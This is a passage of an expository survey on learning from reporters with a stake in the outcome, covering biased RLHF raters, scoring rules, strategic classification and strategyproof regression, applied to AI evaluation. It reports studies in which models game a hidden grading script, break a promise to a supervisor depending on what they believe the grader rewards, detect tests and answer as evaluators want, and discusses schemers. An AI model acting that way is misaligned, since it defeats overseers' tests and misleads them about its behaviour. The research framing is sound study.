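# Learning from data reported by parties with a stake in the outcome

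## Who reports, what they stand to gain, and how a learner uses it

Many machine-learning systems learn from reports, such as a rater's preference between two answers, an applicant's form, a forecaster's probability, or a language model's grade for another model's work. Standard statistical methods treat these reports as honest but imperfect measurements. That assumption fails when the reporter (the person, organisation or AI model that supplies the report) gains from a particular conclusion. The reporter's stake is whatever it gains or loses from the conclusion, apart from any payment for the report itself. Economists have long studied this problem as mechanism design, the design of rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know. The problem matters for AI because developers shape and check their models largely through the judgements of people and other models.

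Suppose an annotator works for a firm that is training a chatbot and owns shares in a running-shoe company. She is asked to choose between two answers to a question about shoes. One recommends a shoe from the company she owns shares in, and the other recommends a rival's. She thinks the rival's answer is slightly better but chooses the first. The firm adds her choice to the dataset it uses to train the chatbot, which then advises people who have never heard of her. If the shoe company's sales rise as a result, so does the value of her shares.

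The annotator is invented, but the training step she exploits does change which brands models recommend. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, studied three open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. At the stage where the models learn from comparisons of answers, they became 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the brand that language models tend to recommend instead of the best-known one. Hardly any of the comparisons concerned brands. In 260,000 pairs used to train one family of models, the better-rated answer named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the shift came from the general taste of the AI models that judged the answers. For one model, Tulu 3, the picks did move 8 points toward the brands that its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, recommends (90% interval 2 to 14), though nothing suggests that GPT-4o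 gains by this. Comparisons can apparently pass on a slant without mentioning its subject, which makes it easier for the shareholder to introduce one and harder for an auditor to find it.

Her click is part of a loop in which a model learns from a report, is deployed, and has consequences for the reporter. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, model this loop for a navigation app. In each round, drivers state as a number between 0 and 1 how strongly they favour one of two descriptions of the traffic. The platform takes a weighted average, fine-tunes its language model on the result, and later adjusts each driver's weight according to accuracy. It can judge accuracy because road sensors eventually show whether the route was congested, but no sensor can check shoe advice. Hao and Duan assume that drivers want influence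 over the average, or payment. By contrast, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that labellers care about what the trained model finally does, as the shareholder does.

### Noise, low effort, corruption and stakes

Some errors are random. A rater who misreads a sentence or hits the wrong button is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Averaging reduces such errors. The typical error of an average of $n$ independent reports is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many reports reduce it to a tenth.

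A low-effort reporter submits a judgment without examining the thing being judged. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes students who graded each other's work and earned credit for accuracy. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every classmate 80% could score 96% for accuracy without reading anything. Averaging a thousand such grades still gives 80%, whatever the quality of the work. Lazy raters who flip coins do less harm. They pull every result toward an even split, but the better answer still comes out ahead in a large enough sample.

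Arbitrary corruption means that some share of the data could take any value, because of a software fault, a vandal or an attacker. Statisticians guard against it without considering motive. They assume that at most, say, 5% of reports are bad and look for an estimate, such as the median, that those reports could not move far, whatever their values. Collecting more reports does not reduce the error that bad ones can cause if their share stays the same.

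Unlike a careless or random rater, the shareholder always errs in the same direction. Suppose that honest raters would pick the answer with her brand 40% of the time, and that one rater in five has a stake like hers and always picks it. That answer then wins 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of comparisons. A careful analyst would call this a tie after 100 comparisons, when the standard error is 5 percentage points, but would confidently declare the wrong winner after 10,000, when it is half a point. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes current practice as simple averaging, which doesn't correct this bias.

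She also reacts to the rule. If the firm starts to discard raters who always favour one brand, she can favour it only when the answers are close, which makes her harder to filter out than a vandal. But her reaction can also help the learner, meaning whoever or whatever turns the reports into a model, score or decision. If the learner knows what she wants, it can sometimes pick a rule under which telling the truth serves her best. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same distinction between strategic labellers and adversarial corruption, and for that reason use mechanism design instead of robust statistics.

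An error that survives averaging does not prove that the people reporting have a stake in the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that people often have no settled opinion on questions of value and construct one from cues in the question, which involves no strategy. OpenAI acknowledged something similar in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where its labellers' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on being paid, and on who was paying.

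### What the reporter controls

The shareholder controls a comparison between two items. Other reporters control other things, and the theory changes accordingly.

Sometimes the reporter controls only the features that a rule will judge and gives no verdict. A job applicant who learns that a screening program counts certain keywords can add them to a CV without gaining any skill. Language models do much the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes a transcript in which a model added an irrelevant string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grading script checked for it.

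A label is a judgment of a single item. Students in a peer-graded class give marks that may affect their own standing. GPT-4o rated individual answers for Tulu 3's training data, and its ratings determined which answers counted as better. Machines can also supply comparisons, as when a language model judged half of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, which, like Tulu 3, is one of the open models in Parikh's study.

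Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to give their forecast more weight in a platform's final prediction. Similarly, a coding model might give its own patch a 95% chance of passing hidden tests when a lower figure would get the patch rejected.

Reporters also supply data about themselves. Hao and Duan point to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, who falsely claimed the demographics, experience or devices that better-paid tasks required. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reports of their own motivation with their choices, effort and performance. Some developers train models to confess to breaking instructions and reward those confessions only for honesty.

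### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data is a record of which response a rater preferred. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, it comes from paid raters, products that show users two answers side by side, and thumbs-up buttons. Developers use it where no right answer exists, such as for judging which poem is better, which a program cannot check. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has a test suite, a rater's stake can have little effect on the result.

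To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score $r$. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to output scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the ideal result in closed form. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the trained probability is proportional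 to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut used for Parikh's open models, skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot directly to the comparisons, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

In the shoe example, the brand's answer has a 40% win rate in the honest data, which means a score gap of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. In the data skewed by shareholders, its win rate is 52% and the gap is +0.08. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, training with $\lambda = 1$ reproduces these win rates. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained model gives the brand's answer about 2% of the time on the honest data and 69% of the time on the skewed data. Real chatbots choose among countless answers, so these figures can't be used to predict how any actual product would behave. But they show that a modest bias in the reports can cause a much larger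 change in the model's answers when $\lambda$ is small.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades a model's outputs. Judges and reward models also make errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports tests of such models on pairs of answers that isolate one superficial feature, such as length. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Such features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

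Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the reward model's score, and training pushes the chatbot toward whatever raises it, including padding and flattery. This can happen even when raters report honestly. Raters with a stake in the outcome can add an earlier fault by slanting the choices the reward model learns from, and the usual quality check can miss it. Developers often test a reward model on how well it predicts raters' choices, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy". If those choices are slanted, the model passes by reproducing the slant.

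### Best responses and rules that make honesty pay

A reporter's best response is the report or behaviour that serves the reporter best, given the learner's rule. Suppose three people rate from 0 to 10 how eagerly a chatbot should recommend products, and their true ideals are 2, 5 and 8. If the learner takes the mean, honest reports give 5, but the person at 8 can bring the result closer to their ideal by reporting 10, which raises the mean to 5.67. If the learner takes the median, the result stays at 5 whether that person reports 8 or 10, and a report below 5 would move it further from their ideal.

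The median here is strategyproof, meaning that no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This assumes that each person has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it. A rule is approximately strategyproof if a misreport can gain a reporter at most a small stated amount. Ordinary RLHF behaves more like the mean, but without the ceiling of 10. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when RLHF pools everyone's labels anonymously, a labeller with typical preferences always gains by acting as if they were stronger, for instance by choosing the favoured answer 95% of the time instead of 60%. Exaggerating further always gains the labeller more, so no best report exists. Making RLHF strategyproof has its own drawback, which Kleine Buening and colleagues prove is severe in the worst case.

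For forecasts there is a neater device. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast matches the forecaster's belief. The best-known one, the Brier score, charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance:

- Reporting 0.7 costs, on average, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
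- Reporting 0.9 costs, on average, 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

In general, reporting $q$ instead of the true belief $p$ raises the expected penalty by $(q-p)^2$, so the forecaster does best by reporting $p$. But the rule governs only the payment for accuracy. If an umbrella shop also pays the forecaster $s$ per unit of stated probability, the best report becomes $p + s/2$. With $s = 0.2$, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 80%. The learner can shrink this distortion by multiplying the penalty, but doing so has a cost and requires knowing roughly how large the stake is.

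### What it means for an AI model to have a stake

A shareholder has a stake in the ordinary sense. For a language model, "stake" can mean a trained tendency that acts like an interest, a reward that the report affects, or a goal that the report serves. None of these requires the model to have inner experience.

Parikh found that models made by Anthropic recommend Claude 92% of the time when asked which AI assistant to use, compared with 15% for models from other developers. This may be a habit left over from training, with nothing inside the model that represents a gain, though the same behaviour in an employee would look like loyalty. The pattern doesn't extend to everything a developer sells, since Google's models recommend Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models do.

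Reward is a stake in a stronger sense when a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. To test this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The second described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that values finishing the task. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Because the rates changed this much with the documents, a fixed habit does not explain them.

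A model can also pursue reward as a means to some further goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such a model a schemer. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence over deployed behaviour, for its own sake, and a kludge is a bundle of habits that happens to score well. All three can act identically in training and differently afterwards, as a related post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out. The experiment with the invented documents does not distinguish pursuing reward as an end from pursuing it as a means, and Højmark and colleagues do not claim that it does.

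These cases call for different remedies. Better training data may be enough to remove a habit. A model that pursues reward should report honestly if honesty reliably brings the most reward, so scoring rules apply to it almost literally. With a schemer, the same reward works only while honesty also serves its goal. Outputs alone seldom show which case applies. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists a stable value, a heuristic tied to signs of evaluation, a reward-seeking shortcut and a deceptive policy as possible sources of the same compliant answer.

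### What theorems, experiments and records can each show

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Kleine Buening and colleagues can therefore rule out whole classes of algorithm, even with unlimited data. But they assume that labellers have fixed preferences of a simple mathematical form and distort their answers in whatever way benefits them most. Whether raters paid by the task behave this way is an empirical question, and it depends partly on whether they understand how the learner combines the answers.

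Controlled experiments can answer this question, because the experimenter changes the stake, or the model's information about the grader, and keeps everything else the same. The results support a causal claim about the people or models in the experiment, but the artificial setting is a weakness. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues examined identified a question about graders and users as a test, and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would want.

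Records of deployed systems are realistic, but they usually include neither the truth nor the reporters' motives. Parikh surveyed 102 models as customers receive them and found a taste shared by models from every major developer, but could identify the training stage at which it appears only from the three open training pipelines. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts and test questions with known answers are also not feasible when the reporters are ordinary anonymous users. Lambert observes that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, because commercial developers keep their preference data private. Outsiders who find a slant in such a model also cannot trace it to the people who introduced it.

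## Theorems on subjects who alter the features they are judged by

The number of books in a family's home predicts fairly well how a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with books that nobody will read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of people who change the features they are judged by. The parents aren't lying, since they do own the books, but the number of books no longer predicts school performance as well as it did.

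### The model and its algorithm

The model is a game in which the learner moves first:

1. The learner has examples of subjects' honest features $x$ and their true labels $h(x)$, which are +1 for qualified and −1 for unqualified. It publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features.
2. Each subject sees the rule and may change features $x$ into $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, which the learner also knows. The subject picks the $y$ that maximises $f(y) - c(x,y)$. Call this choice $\Delta(x)$.
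3. The learner's payoff is $\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$, the share of subjects for whom the decision on the altered features matches the truth about the original ones.

Acceptance raises a subject's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so subjects change their features only if they can reach accepted ones for less than 2. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one player, the learner, commits first. The learner plans for the subjects' response in advance instead of retraining after each wave of gaming.

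Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had already treated learning as a Stackelberg game in *Stackelberg games for adversarial prediction problems* (2011). They concentrated on linear rules and on cost functions that grow with the square of the distance a subject moves, and defined the solution for the training sample. Hardt and colleagues define it for the whole population, so they must also prove that a rule chosen on a sample will work on new subjects.

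They can do this efficiently when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and changing from one set to another costs the difference, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. A rejected subject then needs to consider only the price of the cheapest features that the rule accepts. Two rules for which this price is the same accept the same people, even if the rules differ otherwise. The learner therefore loses nothing by considering only rules that accept everything at or above some price.

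The only number left to choose is the bar for acceptance. For each example, the algorithm computes the highest bar that the subject could reach. It then tries each of these bars, along with a rule that rejects everyone, and counts how many examples would get the wrong decision after all the subjects had altered their features. The learner publishes whichever rule makes the fewest errors. With enough examples, that rule's error rate comes within any chosen margin of the lowest that any rule could achieve when subjects respond to it.

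This holds however complicated the true labels are, but the algorithm may still have a high error. It ends up accepting people whose features are hard to fake, and if qualified people don't tend to have such features, even the lowest achievable error may be high.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the learner knows everyone's true label and the costs behave like distances.

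They also tried the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They made up the costs of changing a review (a spammer loses revenue by removing a link but can easily add words) and simulated the spammers' responses, so the algorithm was not tested against real spammers' reactions. In the simulations, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the costs it assumed were somewhat wrong.

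### Raising the bar

Suppose that subjects' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that people with 60 or more are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to a subject and each added point takes effort worth 0.1, so subjects will add up to 10 points if that lets them pass. This assumes that they make the effort even when they would only break even. If the learner sets the passing score at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes. Raising the passing score to 70 means that only the qualified pass.

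| Bar | True scores that pass | Wrong decisions | Average cost to a qualified subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and above | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 55 and above | 5% | 0.03 |
| 70 | 60 and above | none | 0.125 |

With the bar at 70, no one is misclassified, but someone with a true score of 62 now has to spend 0.8 to pass, when they would have passed without spending anything if everyone were honest. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the figure in the last column the social burden. It is the least a qualified person would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified people, including any who would give up instead.

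They prove that the trade-off in the table is general, provided that it costs more to look more qualified and nothing to look less so. Any rule that is more accurate than the one best suited to honest subjects imposes a larger burden. They suggest that institutions should often choose a threshold between the extremes. For example, an aid agency after a disaster can't afford to help everyone who changes their features to qualify, but the people it most wants to reach may find it very hard to change theirs.

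Now suppose half of the subjects, with the same range of true scores, lose 0.2 for each point they add. They can add only 5 points, while the other half can still add 10. A bar of 70 wrongly rejects subjects in the 5-point group whose true scores are 60 to 65. A bar of 65 admits them, but it also wrongly admits subjects in the 10-point group whose true scores are 55 to 60. Either way, 2.5% of all decisions are wrong. A bar of 67 gives the same error rate, because it wrongly admits subjects in the 10-point group from 57 to 60 and wrongly rejects those in the 5-point group from 60 to 62.

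*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that a learner who must apply one rule to everyone, and who chooses it sensibly, wrongly admits people only from the low-cost group and wrongly rejects people only from the high-cost group. In the example, the learner has no reason to prefer one bar to another because every point costs the same. If each point cost more than the one before, the learner would do best with the higher bar and would err only by rejecting qualified people with high costs.

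Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the high-cost group, the seemingly obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. This happens in the example, where only the learner gains. Suppose the bar stands at 65 and a subsidy then covers half of the high-cost group's expenses. Everyone now pays 0.1 a point, so the learner can raise the bar to 70 and make no errors. A high-cost subject with a true score of 62 used to spend 0.6 to reach 65 and now spends 0.8 to reach 70. Low-cost subjects either spend more than before or no longer get in.

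Without a subsidy, the high-cost group's burden is twice the other group's at any bar, so the gap between them grows from 0.03 at a bar of 65 to 0.125 at a bar of 70. Milli and colleagues prove that such a gap never shrinks as the bar rises. They also show that a gap can arise even when everyone faces the same costs. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so they would have to raise their scores more to meet a higher bar. Milli and colleagues used real scores but had to assume the cost of raising them.

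### What a learner can infer from altered features

The theorems so far assume that the learner knows the costs and has honest features to train on. Later theorems drop one or both assumptions. Many of them concern a learner who decides on one subject at a time and then finds out whether the decision was right. Suppose one of $N$ candidate rules is perfect, but the learner doesn't know which. If subjects don't respond to the rule, the learner can follow the majority vote of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates the learner makes at most 10 mistakes.

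Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, prove that this method can keep making mistakes forever when subjects do respond. A star-shaped example from Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, shows how. In a version with job applicants, each of the 1,024 rules accepts only people who hold a different certificate. A qualified applicant has no certificate but could get any one of them. The majority vote accepts nobody, since only one rule accepts each certificate, so the learner rejects her. But if the learner had published any one of the rules, she would have got the certificate it required and been accepted. The mistake therefore eliminates none of the rules, and the learner can make it again with the next applicant.

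To get useful guarantees, theorists limit how far subjects can move. One way is to draw a graph whose points are possible sets of features and whose lines are the moves a subject can make. If no point has more than $k$ lines and the learner chooses among $N$ rules, Ahmadi and colleagues' method makes at most on the order of $k \ln N$ mistakes, and no method without randomness can guarantee fewer than $k-1$. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) extends this to infinite sets of rules by replacing the number of rules with the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how many mistakes a learner may have to make on a set of rules when nobody is gaming. Shao, Blum and Montasser instead let each subject move in any direction within a personal radius that the learner doesn't know.

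| Limit on moves | What the learner sees | Mistakes in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known graph | Honest features, before it picks a rule | about $d \log k$ | Cohen and colleagues |
| Known graph | Altered features only, afterwards | about $dk$ | Cohen and colleagues |
| Unknown graph, one of $M$ | Honest and altered features | at most about $dk \log k + \log M$ | Cohen and colleagues |
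| Unknown personal radius | Honest features, before it picks a rule | at most $\log_2 N$ | Shao and colleagues |
| Unknown personal radius | Features only afterwards, or never | up to $N - 1$ | Shao and colleagues |

How many mistakes a learner makes depends heavily on whether it sees subjects' honest features in time. If subjects have a thousand possible moves, gaming multiplies the mistakes by roughly 10 when the learner sees those features in time and by roughly 1,000 when it doesn't, ignoring constant factors. If each subject has a personal limit on how far it can change its features, and there are 1,024 candidate rules, the corresponding bounds are 10 and 1,023 mistakes.

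To achieve the smaller of those two figures, the learner works out how far the subject would have to move to satisfy each remaining rule, and publishes the rule at the median distance. If that rule wrongly rejects the subject, the subject could not move that far, so the perfect rule must be closer and the learner can discard the farther half. After a wrong acceptance, the learner discards the nearer half by the same reasoning. This works only because subjects move within a radius, so the rules can be ordered by distance. When subjects can make arbitrary sets of moves, seeing honest features first no longer helps much in the worst case.

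Worst cases of this kind can take a long time, since forcing 1,023 mistakes on a learner that randomises takes about a million subjects. A learner that can practise before its decisions count is also better off, at least when it knows the graph. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can accept everyone for a while and observe features that nobody had reason to alter.

Better guarantees exist for linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that use only altered features and still make a finite number of mistakes. Two of them can also guarantee that subjects alter their features only finitely often, because the rule settles where nobody gains by altering them. This requires a clear gap between the unaltered features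 of qualified and unqualified people, and the learner must know how hard features are to alter.

### Secret rules

Lenders and others often keep their decision rules secret because they fear people will game them. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can work them out from the decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the credit score used by the country's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA.

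*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies subjects who have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results. It defines the price of opacity as the learner's error rate when subjects respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. A slightly wrong guess can have a large effect, because subjects who alter their features tend to stop right at the boundary.

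When the bar is 70, a one-point misunderstanding can raise the learner's error rate from zero to 10%. If subjects believe the bar is 69, everyone with a true score from 60 to 69 presents a 69 and fails. Those between 69 and 70 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The learner therefore rejects every qualified person with a true score below 70. If subjects believe the bar is 71, only those between 60 and 61 give up, and the error rate is 1%.

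Hiding the rule can also help. Suppose the learner never raised the bar from 60. If it publishes the bar, it admits unqualified people from 50 up. If it hides the bar and subjects guess 59, the same people stop at 59 and the learner correctly rejects them. Ghalme and colleagues accept that the price of opacity can be negative like this, but show that it must be positive if, roughly, the wrong guess changes the outcome for enough people to outweigh the mistakes the rule was making anyway. In their experiments on loan requests, the price of opacity could be large, and secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

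Keeping the decision rule secret therefore helps a learner who has done nothing else about gaming, but tends to hurt one who has already raised the threshold to allow for it. Secrecy works best when subjects have no information about the rule.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study subjects who can't see the learner's current rule but know its earlier ones, as when universities publish past cut-off scores. Subjects aim at an average of past rules in which each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, the learner makes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as it would if it published its current rule, which is ten times as many when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Even after the learner has found a perfect rule, it keeps making mistakes while subjects aim at the old ones. When subjects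 remember only the latest rule, the factor is instead the number of different honest features that could be altered into the same reported features. These lower bounds apply to learners who don't randomise, and don't cover a secret test that someone uses once.

Ahmadi and colleagues consider a learner who draws a rule at random for each subject and can either reveal it before the subject responds or keep it secret. If subjects know only the probabilities, the learner can make many times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule. Its extra mistakes per subject, relative to that rule, shrink toward zero over time if it shows each subject the rule it has drawn. A qualified subject who knows exactly what the rule requires can meet it, which the learner also wants.

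### Gaming and improvement

All of these theorems assume that subjects can change their features without changing their true labels. Suppose instead that subjects gain their extra points by studying, and that studying makes them qualified. A bar of 60 then classifies everyone correctly, because people who start between 50 and 60 study until they deserve to pass. If the learner raises the bar to 70 to guard against gaming, those people can't reach it, so they don't study and the learner loses applicants who would have become qualified.

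*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) turns this into a definition. A rule encourages improvement if subjects' true labels are better on average after they respond to it than before. Otherwise it encourages gaming. The paper's example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will be better at it. If skilled people just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions won't make applicants any better at the job. The company's past records could look the same in both cases, because they show that skill and contributions go together but not which causes which.

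Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal discovery, because anyone with a general method for designing such rules could use it to work out which features cause which.

A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only an effect of the true label and none of its causes. An exam score doesn't make anyone skilled, yet a rule based on it will lead people to study if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. The learner therefore has to know how hard it is for people to change each feature in different ways, as well as which features cause the label.

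*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* contains an objection to this framework.

The 2024 paper points out that people often change a visible feature through unobserved actions, only some of which affect the true label. Calling the feature itself causal or non-causal may then mean little. The paper proposes instead to model people as imitating those who qualify, with uncertain results.

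The effect of a subsidy also depends on whether it pays for recourse (the changes that a system recommends to people it has rejected) or for manipulation. In the model of *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), a subsidy lowers the cost of recourse but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, the social cost to both groups and the gap between those costs fall toward zero. Hu and colleagues' subsidy pays for manipulation, which gives the learner a reason to raise the threshold for acceptance.

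### When the subject is an AI model or its developer

These theorems usually concern applicants, students and spammers, but AI evaluations have a similar structure. An evaluator sets a test for a developer's model, and the result may decide whether the developer can release the model. The developer can choose training data with the test in mind. Training can also push the model toward whatever passes the test, without anyone intending it.

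The cost function is the hardest part to carry over to safety testing. A bar of 70 works only because the learner knows that a point costs 0.1. If a point really costs 0.05, subjects can add 20 points, everyone from 50 up passes, and the learner makes as many mistakes as if it had never raised the bar. An evaluator would have to guess how much a developer spends to raise a safety test score by one point through training on similar questions. If that amount is close to zero, no bar will separate safe models from unsafe ones. Costs probably differ between developers too. If a large company can produce practice questions more cheaply than a small one, Hu and colleagues' result suggests that a bar high enough to stop the large company from passing unsafe models would fail some of the small company's sound models.

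Training can also search through far more moves than a person would think of, because reinforcement learning tries many outputs and reinforces those that score well. So $k$ may be enormous, and Cohen and colleagues show that without a limit on $k$, even some very simple sets of rules become impossible to learn. Training doesn't need a published rule to search this way. In the transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the grading script was hidden, but the model still added code to satisfy it. Keeping a test secret is more likely to work if the developer never trains against it or sees its results.

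Training may change the true label as well. A developer who trains a model on a test of refusing dangerous requests may get one that refuses them everywhere, or one that refuses them only when they look like the test. Both models get the same score. The evaluator faces the same causal question as the company hiring programmers but, unlike the company, can run the same model thousands of times and vary the wording and setting to see what the refusals depend on.

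The bounds on mistakes are less reassuring for model evaluation than for loans. They assume the learner finds out after each decision whether it was right. A lender eventually sees who repays, but an evaluator may not discover for a long time that it passed a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. A guarantee of at most 10 mistakes is also of little use if a single mistake could do serious harm.

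Evaluators could still borrow one idea from the theorems: obtain features the subject hasn't altered. The closest equivalent is a checkpoint from before the developer began training against the test. Comparing its score with the finished model's would show how much of the score came from that training, but not whether the training made the model safer or only better at the test.

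## Theorems on labellers who want to steer the trained model

A labeller can do more than a loan applicant who games a lender's existing rule, because the learner builds its rule from the labeller's reports.

Suppose five people are asked how many sentences a chatbot's answers should have. Their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. If the result is the mean of the reports, honest reports give 5, and the last person can raise it to 11 by reporting 41. If the result is the median, honest reports give 4, and nothing the last person reports will raise it.

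The median is less accurate than the mean. The squared distances from the true values add up to 55 for the median and 50 for the mean, which is the lowest possible total, so the median does only 10% worse here. If three people want 0 and two want 1, it does 67% worse (2 against 1.2), and in large groups with a nearly even split the ratio of the two totals approaches 2. The price of strategyproofness is the worst-case ratio between the total for the best strategyproof rule and the total for the best rule that could assume honesty.

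Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, recount a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin. Every strategyproof rule for this problem that treats all reporters alike combines their reports with some numbers that the learner fixes in advance, and takes the median of them all.

### Fitting a line

Most learners want a prediction that varies from case to case. Chen and colleagues give the example of Zara, a fashion chain that forecast demand at each store partly from store managers' requests. Many managers distorted their requests because popular items were scarce. In the model, everyone's features are public. Each person reports one label and wants the prediction for their own features to be close to their true label.

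Ordinary least squares fails here for the same reason as the mean. Least absolute deviations, which picks the line with the smallest total vertical distance to the points, succeeds for the same reason as the median. To see why, hold everyone's report fixed except one person's. For each prediction $z$ that the learner could make for her, let $g(z)$ be the smallest total distance it could then achieve for everyone else. If she reports $\hat y$, the learner picks the $z$ that minimises

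$$g(z) + |z - \hat y|$$

Her report pulls the prediction toward it with the same strength at any distance. The opposing pull from the other reports grows as $z$ moves away from the value that fits them best. The prediction therefore follows her report only up to a certain point, and exaggerating beyond that point has no effect. With least squares, the second term is $(z-\hat y)^2$, so the pull of her report grows with the exaggeration.

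The other people's reports determine an interval, and the prediction is the point in it nearest to her report. In the example with five people, the interval for the last person runs from 3 to 4. Chen and colleagues prove that every strategyproof regression rule works like this, though rules differ in how they set the interval. Least absolute deviations also resists groups who coordinate their lies, but it stops being strategyproof if one person controls several points, as a manager of several stores would.

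Least absolute deviations can be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues proved that, with $n$ people, its squared error is at most $n$ times that of least squares, and that any strategyproof rule must sometimes have twice the squared error of least squares. They left open whether any strategyproof rule could guarantee a factor below $n$.

Suppose a learner predicts each shop's demand as a constant times its size. Eleven shops of size 1 need 2 units each, and one shop of size 10 needs 10 units.

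| Rule | Units per point of size | Prediction for the large shop | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.10 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Least absolute deviations | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Leverage-weighted absolute deviations | 1 | 10 | 11 |

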